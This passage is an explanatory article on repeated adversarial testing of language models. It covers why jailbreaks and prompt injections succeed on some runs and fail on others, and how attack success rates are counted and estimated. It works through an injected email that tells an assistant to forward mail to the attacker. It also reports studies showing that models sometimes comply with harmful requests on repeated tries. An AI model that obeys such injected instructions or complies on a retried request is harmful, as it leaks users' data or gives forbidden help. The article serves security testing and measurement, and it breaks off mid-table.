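# Repeated runs in adversarial tests of language models: what they measure and what they cannot show

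## What is a repeated adversarial test?

In a repeated adversarial test, a tester sends the same attack to the same AI system several times under fixed conditions and counts how often it succeeds. Testers use this method on language models, the programs behind chatbots and software assistants. These programs produce text piece by piece and usually pick each piece partly at random, which is one reason an attack can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Some tests use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce what it should refuse, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. Others use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

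In a repeated adversarial test, a tester runs the same attack on a language model several times and records how often it succeeds. For example, a tester sends an assistant that summarises incoming email a hidden instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an address the tester controls. The tester sends the same email ten times. The assistant refuses the instruction and writes its summary in seven runs, and forwards the message in the other three.

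A single success was enough to show that the attack can work against the system as it was that day. The same input can lead to different outcomes, so one run would have been a poor guide. If the true success rate is 30%, a single run ends in a refusal seven times out of ten. The ten runs also give the tester a rough estimate of the success rate. They don't directly show what would happen with a differently worded email, or with the same assistant after its next update.

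In an SQL injection, a long-established attack on websites, the attacker slips database commands into an input field. The database responds to the same input in the same way every time, so a tester can learn a good deal from one attempt. In *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, a post on the security firm NCC Group's blog, Selvi (2024) warned against testing language models the same way, because their responses to the same input can vary. In Selvi's example, an injected instruction should have made an application answer "Secure" whatever the input. The application answered "Insecure", and a tester used to databases might have declared it safe. It answered "Secure" when it received the same input again.

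Selvi advised testers to send the same attack text, or minor variations of it, several times and then to verify every apparent success, because a model can invent something that looks like a success, such as a list of secret instructions that do not exist. The purpose was to find holes, so it hardly mattered whether testers repeated an attack or altered it a little. The difference matters a lot for measurement, because identical repeats add information about one attack, while each variation begins a new one. More recent guidance moves towards measurement. In its guide *AI security testing*, the OWASP AI Exchange, a community project on software security, asks testers of AI agents to report how often they could reproduce a finding instead of a single pass or fail.

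### One trial, from input to verdict

A case is one fixed adversarial input or scenario, with a stated condition for counting the attack as successful. In the example, the case is the email and its scoring rule, which counts the attack as successful if a message from the mailbox arrives at the tester's address. A trial, or run, executes the case once from a fresh start and ends in one verdict.

The trial begins when the test program hands the case to an adapter, the software that connects the program to the system under test. The adapter should deliver the email by the route that ordinary mail takes. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this for injected content so that the same filters apply to the attack as in real use. It warns that testers may have to build a special interface to deliver content this way. A test that pastes the email straight into the model skips those filters, so it measures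 a different system.

The assistant's own software combines the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's request for a summary and the text of the email. The model receives all of this and generates a response, which may include a call to the tool that sends mail. The adapter collects the response and a record of any tool calls, and passes both to the judge.

The judge decides whether the trial counts as a successful attack. It can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. A rule is enough for the email case, because it only has to check the tester's inbox. Jailbreaks are harder to judge, because the judge has to decide whether the text actually provides the forbidden help. After the judge decides, the test program clears the conversation, restores the mailbox and starts the next trial. If it left the earlier exchange in place, the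 second trial would have a different input from the first, so it would not be a repeat.

The configuration is everything that stays the same from trial to trial: the model version, system prompt, tools, sampling settings, safeguards, adapter and judge. The adapter and judge are part of the test rather than the product, but they are included because a change in either can cause a refusal to be recorded as a success.

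Terms vary by publisher. Anthropic's engineering advice on evaluating agents uses "task" for the case and "grader" for the judge, but keeps "trial". Nvidia's garak scanner uses "generator" for the adapter and "detector" for the judge. Microsoft's PyRIT uses "target" and "scorer" for the same two parts, according to the training course *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale*.

### What "30%" can count

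Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. This definition doesn't specify what counts as one attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call the term misleading in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. In the jailbreak studies they examine, the ASR is the share of goals that the attacker reached, where a goal is a harmful request, such as a request for help with a phishing website. Studies differ in how many attempts they make at each goal and how many of those attempts must succeed.

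A tester can count results by response, by case or by suite. Each response gets one verdict, so a percentage of responses describes a group of them. A case has a success rate, which is the probability that it succeeds on one trial under one configuration. The tester estimates this rate from repeated runs. A suite is a collection of cases, and a percentage at that level often means the share of cases that succeeded at least once. The invented suites below each contain 50 cases with ten runs per case, or 500 responses per suite.

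| What happened | Successful responses | Observed success rate of each case | Cases with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case succeeded 3 times | 150 of 500 (30%) | 30% for all 50 | 50 of 50 (100%) |
| 15 cases succeeded 10 times, 35 never | 150 of 500 (30%) | 100% for 15, 0% for 35 | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| 15 cases succeeded once, 35 never | 15 of 500 (3%) | 10% for 15, 0% for 35 | 15 of 50 (30%) |

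A tester could truthfully report "ASR 30%" for any of these rows, but an operator would want to respond to each one differently. In the top row, every attack eventually succeeds. In the middle row, 15 cases are reliably vulnerable, and the test found no others. The bottom row has just as many vulnerable cases, but a single attempt at one of them would usually fail.

Real results can vary just as much with the unit of counting. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) had the small open model Llama 2-7B-Chat answer 50 harmful requests 100 times each, with no jailbreak applied. Their crudest judge, which checks only for the absence of stock refusal phrases, gave an ASR of 100%. In their main benchmark, where each unmodified request got one response, the same judge gave Llama 2 an ASR of 0%. The 100% means that every request got at least one answer without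 a listed refusal phrase. It does not show that most of the 5,000 answers were harmful, and some of those that Nguyen and colleagues inspected were incoherent. A stricter judge, a language model that also scored how specific and convincing each answer was, put the repeated-run figure at 50%. Nobody had independently validated that judge for this use, and Llama 2 is an old model, so these numbers are a poor guide to current products.

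The same confusion can change which attack looks better. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for an established rival on the same model. The new method drew 392 responses per request, a scoring model picked one, and the attack counted as a success if that response passed the judge. The rival got a single response per request. The new method may still be the better attack, but the two percentages cannot show that, because they measure success over different numbers of responses.

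### Repeatability and reproducibility

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) defines three terms for how closely repeated measurements of the same or similar objects agree. Repeatability is the agreement when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location all stay the same and the measurements are made within a short time. Intermediate precision is the agreement when the procedure and location stay the same but the measurements are spread over a longer period, during which other conditions may change. Reproducibility is the agreement when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ.

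The ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* treats repeatability and reproducibility as the two extremes of variation. Results vary least when every influence is held constant (repeatability) and most when the influences are free to change (reproducibility). The standard covers results on a continuous scale, such as a weight or a concentration, so applying it to yes-or-no verdicts is an analogy.

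The analogy is still useful. Ten runs of the email case through one adapter, on one afternoon, with one judge, test only repeatability. Suppose the adapter cut off the end of every long email, including the hidden instruction. All ten runs would end in refusals, but the attack would never have reached the model. JCGM calls this a systematic error, meaning one that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements. More runs of the same kind will not expose it, but a second adapter written by someone else might.

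The analogy needs care in two places. When a laboratory weighs the same piece of metal ten times, it treats the scatter as error around one true weight. In an attack test, part of the scatter belongs to the model being tested. The three successes are part of the model's behavior, not instrument errors, and the tester wants to measure how often they occur. It is also difficult to say what counts as the instrument. The adapter and the judge clearly do, so if a new judge gives different verdicts on the same responses, the measurement has failed to reproduce. A new model version changes the object being measured, so a different result may be correct.

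### From ten runs to a wider claim

A report that the attack succeeded in three of ten runs describes only those runs. Readers almost always want to know what to expect in future runs too, which requires an inference. Three kinds of inference are common.

The best supported inference from these trials is about the success rate of this case under this configuration. The trials sample that rate directly, so ordinary statistics can put limits on the error, provided that each trial starts fresh and the configuration doesn't change. These limits narrow with more trials, but with ten they are still wide. Three successes in ten are compatible, on a standard 95% interval, with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%.

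Inferring from these cases to other cases is weaker, and more runs of the same case don't help. A thousand trials of one email would give a precise estimate of its success rate but no information about a second email. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the situation to a clinical trial, where the survival rate among the participants is a fact about them, but a claim about patients in general depends on which patients the participants represent. Similarly, a claim about attacks in general depends on which population of attacks the suite's cases represent, and a collection assembled from published examples may not represent any population that the team could describe.

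Even variants of a single attack can behave differently. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose that testers report how much the best variant's success rate exceeds the average across variants, and the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeds. That share can't be calculated from the variants' individual success rates alone. If two variants each succeed on 30% of requests, an attacker who tries both will succeed on between 30% and 60%, depending on how much the two sets of requests overlap.

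The weakest inference is from the tested configuration to another, such as from last month's model version to the current one, or from a test setup to the live product. The trials include no observations of the other configuration. To justify the inference, the tester has to know what changed and have reasons to think the change is harmless. Otherwise, the tester has to run the cases again. OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to use the model versions, prompts, tools and permissions of the production system, which removes the need for this inference on the day of the test. The need returns when the operator changes any of these, and OWASP also recommends rerunning the test regularly.

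## Why can the same attack succeed on one run and fail on the next?

One reason is that a language model picks each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) in its response partly at random, and each pick changes the odds for the tokens after it. The servers running the model also introduce small numerical differences. AI agents use tools and web pages whose contents can change between runs.

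### How the model picks a token

The model uses all the text so far, including the attacker's email, to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support assistant with four possible next tokens. Their scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%.

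A program called the decoder then selects one token. Under greedy decoding, it always selects the most probable one. Under sampling, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and each token is assigned a part of that range equal in length to its probability. In the example, a draw below 0.64 selects the lookup, and a draw between 0.64 and 0.84 selects the escalation. The decoder adds the selected token to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again for the next position.

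Three settings control the draw. Temperature is a number that divides every score before softmax. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, which favours the leading token, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. Top-p cuts off the unlikely tokens. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least p, and samples only from that list. The seed is the starting number for the algorithm that generates the draws, and it fully determines them even though they look random.

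### A refusal with probability 0.9

Suppose an attack leaves a model with two possible first tokens. At temperature 1, the token that begins a refusal ("I can't help with that") has a probability of 0.9 and the token that begins a compliant answer ("Sure") has a probability of 0.1, so the odds of a refusal are 9 to 1. Dividing the tokens' scores by a temperature T raises these odds to the power 1/T. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 9², or 81 to 1, and the refusal token's probability rises to 81/82, or about 0.988. At temperature 2, the odds become the square root of 9, or 3 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.75.

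| Temperature | Odds of a refusal token | Probability of a refusal token | Chance of at least one compliant opening in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | 12% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 65% |
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 94% |

A tester who sends this attack to the same model ten times will probably see at least one compliant opening at temperature 1 but none at temperature 0.5. The exact figures depend on how many alternative tokens share the remaining 0.1 probability. If ten compliant tokens each have a probability of 0.01 at temperature 1, the refusal token's probability falls to 49% at temperature 2, because the higher temperature raises the probability of each of the ten.

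Top-p sampling can exclude the compliant opening. At temperature 1 and a top-p of 0.8, the refusal token meets the threshold by itself, so the decoder discards "Sure" and every run opens with a refusal. At temperature 2, the refusal token has a probability of only 0.75, which is below the threshold, so the decoder keeps "Sure" as a candidate.

The seed determines which possible outcome a run produces. If draws from 0 to 0.9 select the refusal token, a draw of 0.95 selects "Sure". If the tester fixes the seed and everything else stays the same, the next run makes the same draw and gives the same response. Fixing the seed is useful to an engineer who wants to replay a failure, but a tester who wants a success rate should avoid it, because ten runs with one seed are in effect one run copied ten times. Some commercial services let customers set a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal note that these services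 may promise only best-effort repeatability because their underlying systems can change.

The first token matters so much because it becomes part of the text that the model continues. A reply that starts with "Sure" is more likely to continue with help, while one that starts with "I can't" will probably continue as a refusal. The example is simplified, because a model can also agree and then stop short, or apologise and help anyway. The probability of a compliant first token is therefore only a rough guide to the case success rate.

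### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats it as an instruction to decode greedily, always choosing the most probable token. No token is sampled at random, so the same attack should produce the same response every time, but in practice the responses often differ.

This happens partly because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with the large number, it gets 1,234, rounds to 1,230, adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240. A language model computes each score from very long sums of this kind.

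A common explanation for why the order of additions changes between runs was that graphics processors do many calculations in parallel and add up the results in whatever order they finish. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reject this explanation for ordinary text generation, noting that a graphics processor can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and give exactly the same answer each time. They attribute the variation to batching. A server processes several customers' requests together to save time, and the size of the batch affects how the processor splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which no individual customer can see or control, so the same request can get slightly different token scores at different moments. When two tokens are almost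 tied for first place, that difference is enough to swap them, and the rest of the response follows from the new token.

He and colleagues measured the effect by sending one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0. According to *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, a blog post about the work, they got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with one token and 8 with another. The team then rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 outputs matched. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the slowdown from that first implementation at about 61.5%, which helps explain why a commercial service might not use it.

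LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) builds on this work with a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) instead keeps the fast calculations, then checks the generated tokens and undoes any that fail, so only requests that need identical output require the extra computation. Besides batching, the reuse of stored results can also change the output. Servers often store intermediate results to avoid processing the same opening text twice. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that reusing them could change the output even when every request was sent alone, which rules out the influence of other customers' requests. In a repeated test, this could make the first trial differ from the rest, because only later trials have stored results to reuse.

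*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports, from tests on several models and processors, that these numerical differences have a significant effect on tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1. They are therefore more likely to change the result of an attack when the model is about equally likely to refuse or comply than when it refuses almost every time.

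Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested how often batching changes whether a model refuses by running the same prompts through three small open models at temperature 0 under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer found changed verdicts in 0.51% of comparisons on safety prompts. A manual review of 63 candidate changes confirmed only 17, lowering the estimate to about 0.16%. Many of the others were just reworded refusals. In a wider set of 15 models, also scored automatically, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered changes in the other direction by 159 to 81.

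Kadadekar also reran 55 of the prompts whose scores had changed. The verdict changed again for 22 of them with the standard calculations, and for none with calculations that don't depend on the batch. This is good evidence that batching caused those changes. The evidence is weaker for large commercial models, because the rerun covered only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Another limitation is that only one person did the manual review.

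### Larsen's study of refusal stability

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted in December 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how often refusals change between runs. Larsen gave four open models, each with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, 876 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench (491) and HarmBench (385), without any jailbreak. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), for a total of 70,080 responses. A language model then labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

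Larsen's Safety Stability Index is the share of a request's responses that received the most common label. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, so its index is 10/20, or 0.50. A request whose 20 responses all received the same label scores 1. Larsen calls a request unstable if it scores below 0.8, and counts it as flipped if any label differs from the others.

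| Model | Requests that flipped, 5 runs at temperature 0 | Requests that flipped, 5 runs at temperature 1 | Requests that flipped, all 20 runs | Unstable requests, all 20 runs | Mean stability index, all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% | 6.7% | 0.965 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% | 10.4% | 0.944 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% | 12.0% | 0.938 |
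| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% | 11.8% | 0.938 |

Larsen's figure of 18% to 28% of requests flipping comes from all 20 runs. Those runs mix four temperatures, so they are not strict repeats of one configuration. The five-run columns are closer to what a tester would see from repeating a case under fixed settings. As expected, every model had more flips at temperature 1 than at temperature 0. The average index changed much less, from 0.977 at temperature 0 to 0.942 at temperature 1, because most requests got the same label every time at any temperature.

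Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, so more variation did not mean more harmful answers. Larsen suggests that the models may have become less coherent at that setting rather than more careful.

Many of the flips were also mild, such as a move from a refusal to a partial answer. The average flip rate across the four models was 24.9% when these moves counted, but fell to 11.4% when Larsen grouped partial answers with refusals, so that only full compliance counted as a success. The type of request made a large difference too. In a separate analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 about self-harm. Copyright requests make up about an eighth of the set, so responses to requests for dangerous instructions are likely to vary less than the averages suggest.

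The flips at temperature 0 are harder to interpret. Llama gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%, so the wording changed much more often than the verdict. The judge caused some of the flips by labeling identical texts differently, including at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81. Even so, the flip rates of 5% to 12% are far above Kadadekar's 0.16%. Part of the gap comes from how flips were counted. Larsen used three labels and counted any disagreement among five runs, while Kadadekar compared batch conditions and corrected the estimate by hand. The models also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the gap is real.

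Larsen also found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority label of the five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The majority label describes how the model usually behaves, but an attacker needs only one success. A request that gets full compliance in two of five runs still counts as a refusal if the other three refused. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. Larsen estimates that the median combination in that group would take about two attempts to produce a compliant answer. The estimate excludes the other 87%, which never produced one in the test.

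Larsen's study used only five seeds per temperature, which gives a coarse estimate for any one request, and no human checked a sample of the labels. Models may also respond differently to plain requests than to jailbreaks, which attackers design to push a model towards the boundary between refusing and complying. The models tested are small by current standards, and size seems to affect consistency. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (2026), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times and counted a question as consistent if at least nine answers agreed. At temperature 0.3, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were consistent on 53% to 79% of questions, and three with roughly 50 to 70 billion on 96% to 99%. If refusals follow the same pattern, Larsen's rates are too high for larger models. This is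 only weak evidence, though, because choosing one of four letters is a much simpler task than deciding whether to refuse.

### Why agents vary more

Picking a different token may change an agent's action, where in a chatbot it might change only the wording. In Hydari and Iqbal's customer-support example, the command that looks up an order differs by a few tokens from the one that passes the case to a human. The two commands return different information, which the agent adds to the text it uses to make its next decision.

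Some of the variation comes from outside the model, so fixing the random seed cannot control it. Between two runs, a website may change, a database may gain a record, or a service may respond too slowly and trigger a retry. If the email assistant checks a calendar before it writes its summary, a new appointment changes the text the model reads even though the attacker's email is the same, so the second run is not strictly a repeat of the first.

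In a prompt injection test, an attack can fail because the model never sees the hidden instruction. Suppose the instruction is on a web page that the agent opens in only six of ten runs. A tester who looks only at the final outcome will count ten attempts and may record the other four runs as refusals. A record of every tool call lets the tester separate those four runs from real refusals.

Long tasks give small differences more chances to grow. If two runs have a 95% chance of taking the same action at each step, they will follow the same path through a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Runs of real agents also tend to diverge early. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that early differences carry through the rest of a run and that longer runs vary more. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using business software, found the most variation on complex tasks across several applications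 and the least on simple tasks in a single one. Both studies measure how well agents do ordinary tasks, so they support this explanation but don't show how much attack success varies. Two runs can also take different paths and still receive the same verdict.

Testers can remove much of the outside variation by recording the results of tool calls and playing them back in every trial, or by testing against a saved copy of a website. Hydari and Iqbal recommend this for checking whether a run is reproducible. However, the measured success rate then applies to the frozen setup rather than the live one that real users will encounter.

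### What more runs can average out

Random variation differs from run to run, so its effect on the estimated success rate shrinks as the runs accumulate. For a case with success rate p, the typical error of the estimate after n independent runs is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the true rate is 30%, that is about 14 percentage points after ten runs, 5 after a hundred and 1.4 after a thousand. More runs make the estimate more precise, but the attack still succeeds in some runs and fails in others.

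A systematic error, like the one from an adapter that cuts off every long email, does not shrink with more runs. Suppose the attack in the email case has a true success rate of 30%, but the judge checks the tester's inbox after ten seconds and a third of the forwarded messages arrive later than that. The measured rate will then tend towards 20%. After two recorded successes in ten runs, the 95% interval is about 6% to 51%, which includes the true rate. After 200 in 1,000, the interval narrows to about 18% to 23% and excludes the true rate, so the extra runs make the tester more confident in a wrong estimate.

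Whether an influence counts as random or systematic can depend on how the tester schedules the runs. Server load varies over a day, so its effect will partly average out if the tester spreads the runs over that day. If the tester sends them all within a minute, they may share much the same load, and any effect it has will be present in all of them. Similarly, if the tester fixes the seed or reuses a saved web page, any effect of that seed or page will be present in every run. An influence averages out only over the range of conditions that the tester lets vary between runs.

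## Which numbers summarise repeated runs?

An average success rate does not show how the successes are spread over the cases. For example, two hypothetical suites might each have ten cases, with ten runs per case. In suite A, every case succeeds once. In suite B, one case succeeds in all ten runs and the other nine cases never succeed. Both suites have 10 successes in 100 runs, an average of 10%.

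The table gives the four measures that testers use most, with their values for both suites. In the formulas, p is the probability that a case succeeds on one run, c is the number of successes in n runs of that case, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n (zero if k is larger than n). The tester calculates each measure for each case, then averages over the suite. The suite values use n = 10 and k = 10.

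| Measure | Value if p is known | Estimate from c successes in n runs | Suite A | Suite B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case success rate | p | c/n | 10% | 10% |
| Any-of-k rate | 1 − (1 − p)^k | 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k) | 100% | 10% |
| All-of-k rate | p^k | C(c, k)/C(n, k) | 0% | 10% |
| Pairwise agreement | p² + (1 − p)² | [C(c, 2) + C(n − c, 2)]/C(n, 2) | 0.8 | 1.0 |

The formulas that use p assume that trials of a case are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds for the next.

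### The case success rate and its average

The average case success rate is the chance that a randomly chosen case from the suite succeeds on a single trial. Researchers who test coding models and agents call it pass@1. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* notes that it equals the average score across separate single runs of the whole suite. The paper also says that researchers too rarely report how many runs they used.

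In automated red teaming, where one language model writes attacks on another, testers usually tried each attack once and reported the share that worked. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring each attack separately. They sent each one to the target many times, word for word, with a random seed and no conversation history, and divided its successes by the number of runs. They ran 384 attacks 50 times each at temperature 1, for a total of 19,200 runs. Most of the success rates clustered near zero, but some attacks worked fairly often. Trying each attack once would have given roughly the same average but hidden that pattern.

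Freenor and colleagues call an attack's expected success rate its "discoverability", because an attacker with a limited budget has to choose between repeating one attack and trying others. If the observed rates in the two suites are the true ones, an attacker who picks one case at random and tries it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success in suite A and a 10% chance in suite B. Trying each of the ten cases once instead leaves the chance at 65% in suite A but raises it to 100% in suite B.

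The study is now mainly of historical interest. A 2024 version of GPT-4o wrote the attacks, served as the target and judged the results, so the rates depend heavily on one old model. With fifty runs, the measured rate is typically off by about 4 percentage points for an attack that succeeds 10% of the time and 7 points for one that succeeds 50% of the time. But later work on repeated attacks also starts from the distribution of success rates across cases.

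### Any-of-k and all-of-k rates

If a case succeeds with probability p on each run, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 10%, this probability is 41% for five runs and 65% for ten.

The tester has to estimate the any-of-k rate from a limited number of runs. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) does this by calculating what share of the possible sets of k runs include at least one success. Suppose a case succeeded once in ten runs and the tester wants its any-of-5 rate. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and C(9, 5) = 126 of them leave out the successful run, so the estimate is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Treating the observed 10% as the true success rate would instead give 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the paper shows that this method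 is biased.

A case with a true rate of 10% has an any-of-5 rate of 41%. About 35% of ten-run tests of this case have no successes, and both methods then estimate zero. To offset those zeros, some of the other tests must give estimates above 41%, such as 50%. Over many ten-run tests of this case, Chen and colleagues' estimates average 41%, the correct value, while the shortcut's estimates average about 35%.

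The paper introduced Codex, an early code-writing model, and defined success as writing a program that passed its tests. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem, more than the largest k they needed, because an estimate from exactly k runs varies a lot. In suite A, for example, with ten runs and k = 10, the estimate for each case can only be 0 or 1, depending on whether the case ever succeeded. Every case did, so the any-of-10 rate is 100%. If each case's true success rate is 10%, a second test of ten runs per case would find successes in only six or seven of the ten cases on average.

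*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service tasks for agents, introduced the all-of-k rate under the name pass^k because customers need an agent that solves the same problem every time. A high rate is good in those tests but bad in an attack test, where it means that the attack works reliably. To measure how reliable a defence is, an operator needs the share of cases in which the attack fails in all k trials, which is one minus the any-of-k rate. For k = 10, that share is 0% in suite A and 90% in suite B.

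Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) show in *The Great Pretender* that as k grows, the all-of-k rate falls towards the share of cases that succeed every time. They use this rate as a stricter test of jailbreaks, and success rates in their experiments dropped by up to 30 percentage points when a prompt had to succeed more than once. The any-of-k rate rises with k towards the share of cases that can succeed at all.

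The notation is easy to misread because Monteuuis and colleagues write the all-of-k rate as ASR(k), while other researchers write the any-of-k rate as ASR@k. For suite A with k = 10, the all-of-k rate is 0% and the any-of-k rate is 100%.

Judging errors can also raise the any-of-k rate, since each extra response is another chance for the judge to label a harmless response harmful. In an informal manual review of their repeated-run test, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that 42% of the requests had received a harmful answer, compared with 50% under their stricter judge. They treat this as suggestive evidence, not proof, that repetition exposes real failures.

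### Agreement between runs

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen runs of the same case end in the same verdict. Ten runs form 45 pairs. Each case in suite A has nine failures and one success, so only the 36 pairs of failures agree, and agreement is 36/45, or 0.8. In suite B every pair agrees, so agreement is 1. Larsen's stability index, the share of runs with the most common label, would be 0.9 for suite A and 1 for suite B.

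Suite B therefore gets a perfect score for stability although it contains an attack that always works. If the operator blocked that attack every time, the score would still be 1.0. Agreement depends only on whether the verdicts match, so a case that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.8, the same as one that succeeds once in ten.

Agreement can also be high simply because successes are rare. Runs of two unrelated cases, each with a 10% success rate, would agree 82% of the time because both would usually fail. Suite A's agreement of 0.8 is no better than that. The intra-case correlation corrects for this by measuring how much more alike trials of the same case are than trials of different cases, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical). It equals the variance of the case success rates divided by μ(1 − μ), where μ is the average success rate. If the observed rates are the true rates, it is 0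 for suite A and 1 for suite B.

### Why the suite average misleads

A report often gives only a suite's average success rate, which a reader may put into the any-of-k formula. For k = 10, an average of 10% gives 65% for both suites. That is a fair forecast for suite A if all ten cases have a true rate of 10%. For suite B it is more than six times too high, because one case succeeds on the first try and the other nine never succeed.

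When success rates differ between cases, calculating the any-of-k rate from their average always overestimates it, because the first few percentage points of p raise the rate a lot and later ones add less and less. Calculating the all-of-k rate from the average underestimates it. In suite B, the average gives an all-of-10 rate of 0.1^10, or one in ten billion, but the observed rate is 10%.

The effect also appears in real jailbreak tests. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, re-examined repeated attacks on several commercial models and Llama 3 8B, using 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. The attack altered the request at random each time, so a case here is a request plus a random procedure instead of one fixed text. For any single request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. The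 average of that chance over the suite usually shrank much more slowly, because the attack succeeded early on the easy requests and the remaining ones had tiny success rates. Llama 3 8B was an exception because it had no group of very hard requests, and the attack succeeded on every request within the budget.

The ranking of two attacks can change with the number of tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One changed letters and capitals at random, and the other used a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts. The trained model did better with one try per request, but by 15 tries the random changes did better. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on about 93% of requests and the trained model on 75%, according to the same judge.

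Unequal success rates can also cause problems within a single case. Suppose the email attack succeeds 60% of the time when the assistant's calendar is full and never when it is empty, and the calendar stays the same throughout each batch of runs. If half the batches have a full calendar, the average success rate is 30%. If the runs were independent, two would both succeed 9% of the time. Two runs from the same batch instead both succeed 18% of the time, because a full calendar makes both more likely to succeed. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that a shared hidden condition of this kind can only raise the all-of-k rate above the independent value, and recommends treating a large gap as a warning that the trials are not independent.

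### The beta-binomial model

To forecast the any-of-k rate for more tries than the test contains, a tester needs the distribution of true success rates across cases. The observed rates are a poor substitute because they combine real differences between cases with noise from the limited number of runs, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. If ten cases all had a true rate of 10%, a typical ten-run test would show three or four cases with no successes, about four with one, and two or three with more. Suite A's results are more even than chance would normally produce.

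A beta-binomial model separates the two sources of spread in two steps. In the first step, each case draws its success rate p from a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose height at p is proportional to p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1). The average rate is α/(α + β). In the second step, the case succeeds with probability p on each of its n runs. With B standing for the beta function, a standard mathematical function, the probability of c successes is

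C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β)/B(α, β)

The tester finds the values of α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The any-of-k rate is then 1 − B(α, β + k)/B(α, β), and k can be larger than n. The intra-case correlation is 1/(α + β + 1), so small values of α and β mean the cases differ widely.

The next table keeps the average at 10% and changes only the spread.

| Distribution of case success rates | Intra-case correlation | Any-of-10 rate | Any-of-100 rate | All-of-10 rate |
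|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases at 10% | 0 | 65% | over 99.9% | almost 0% |
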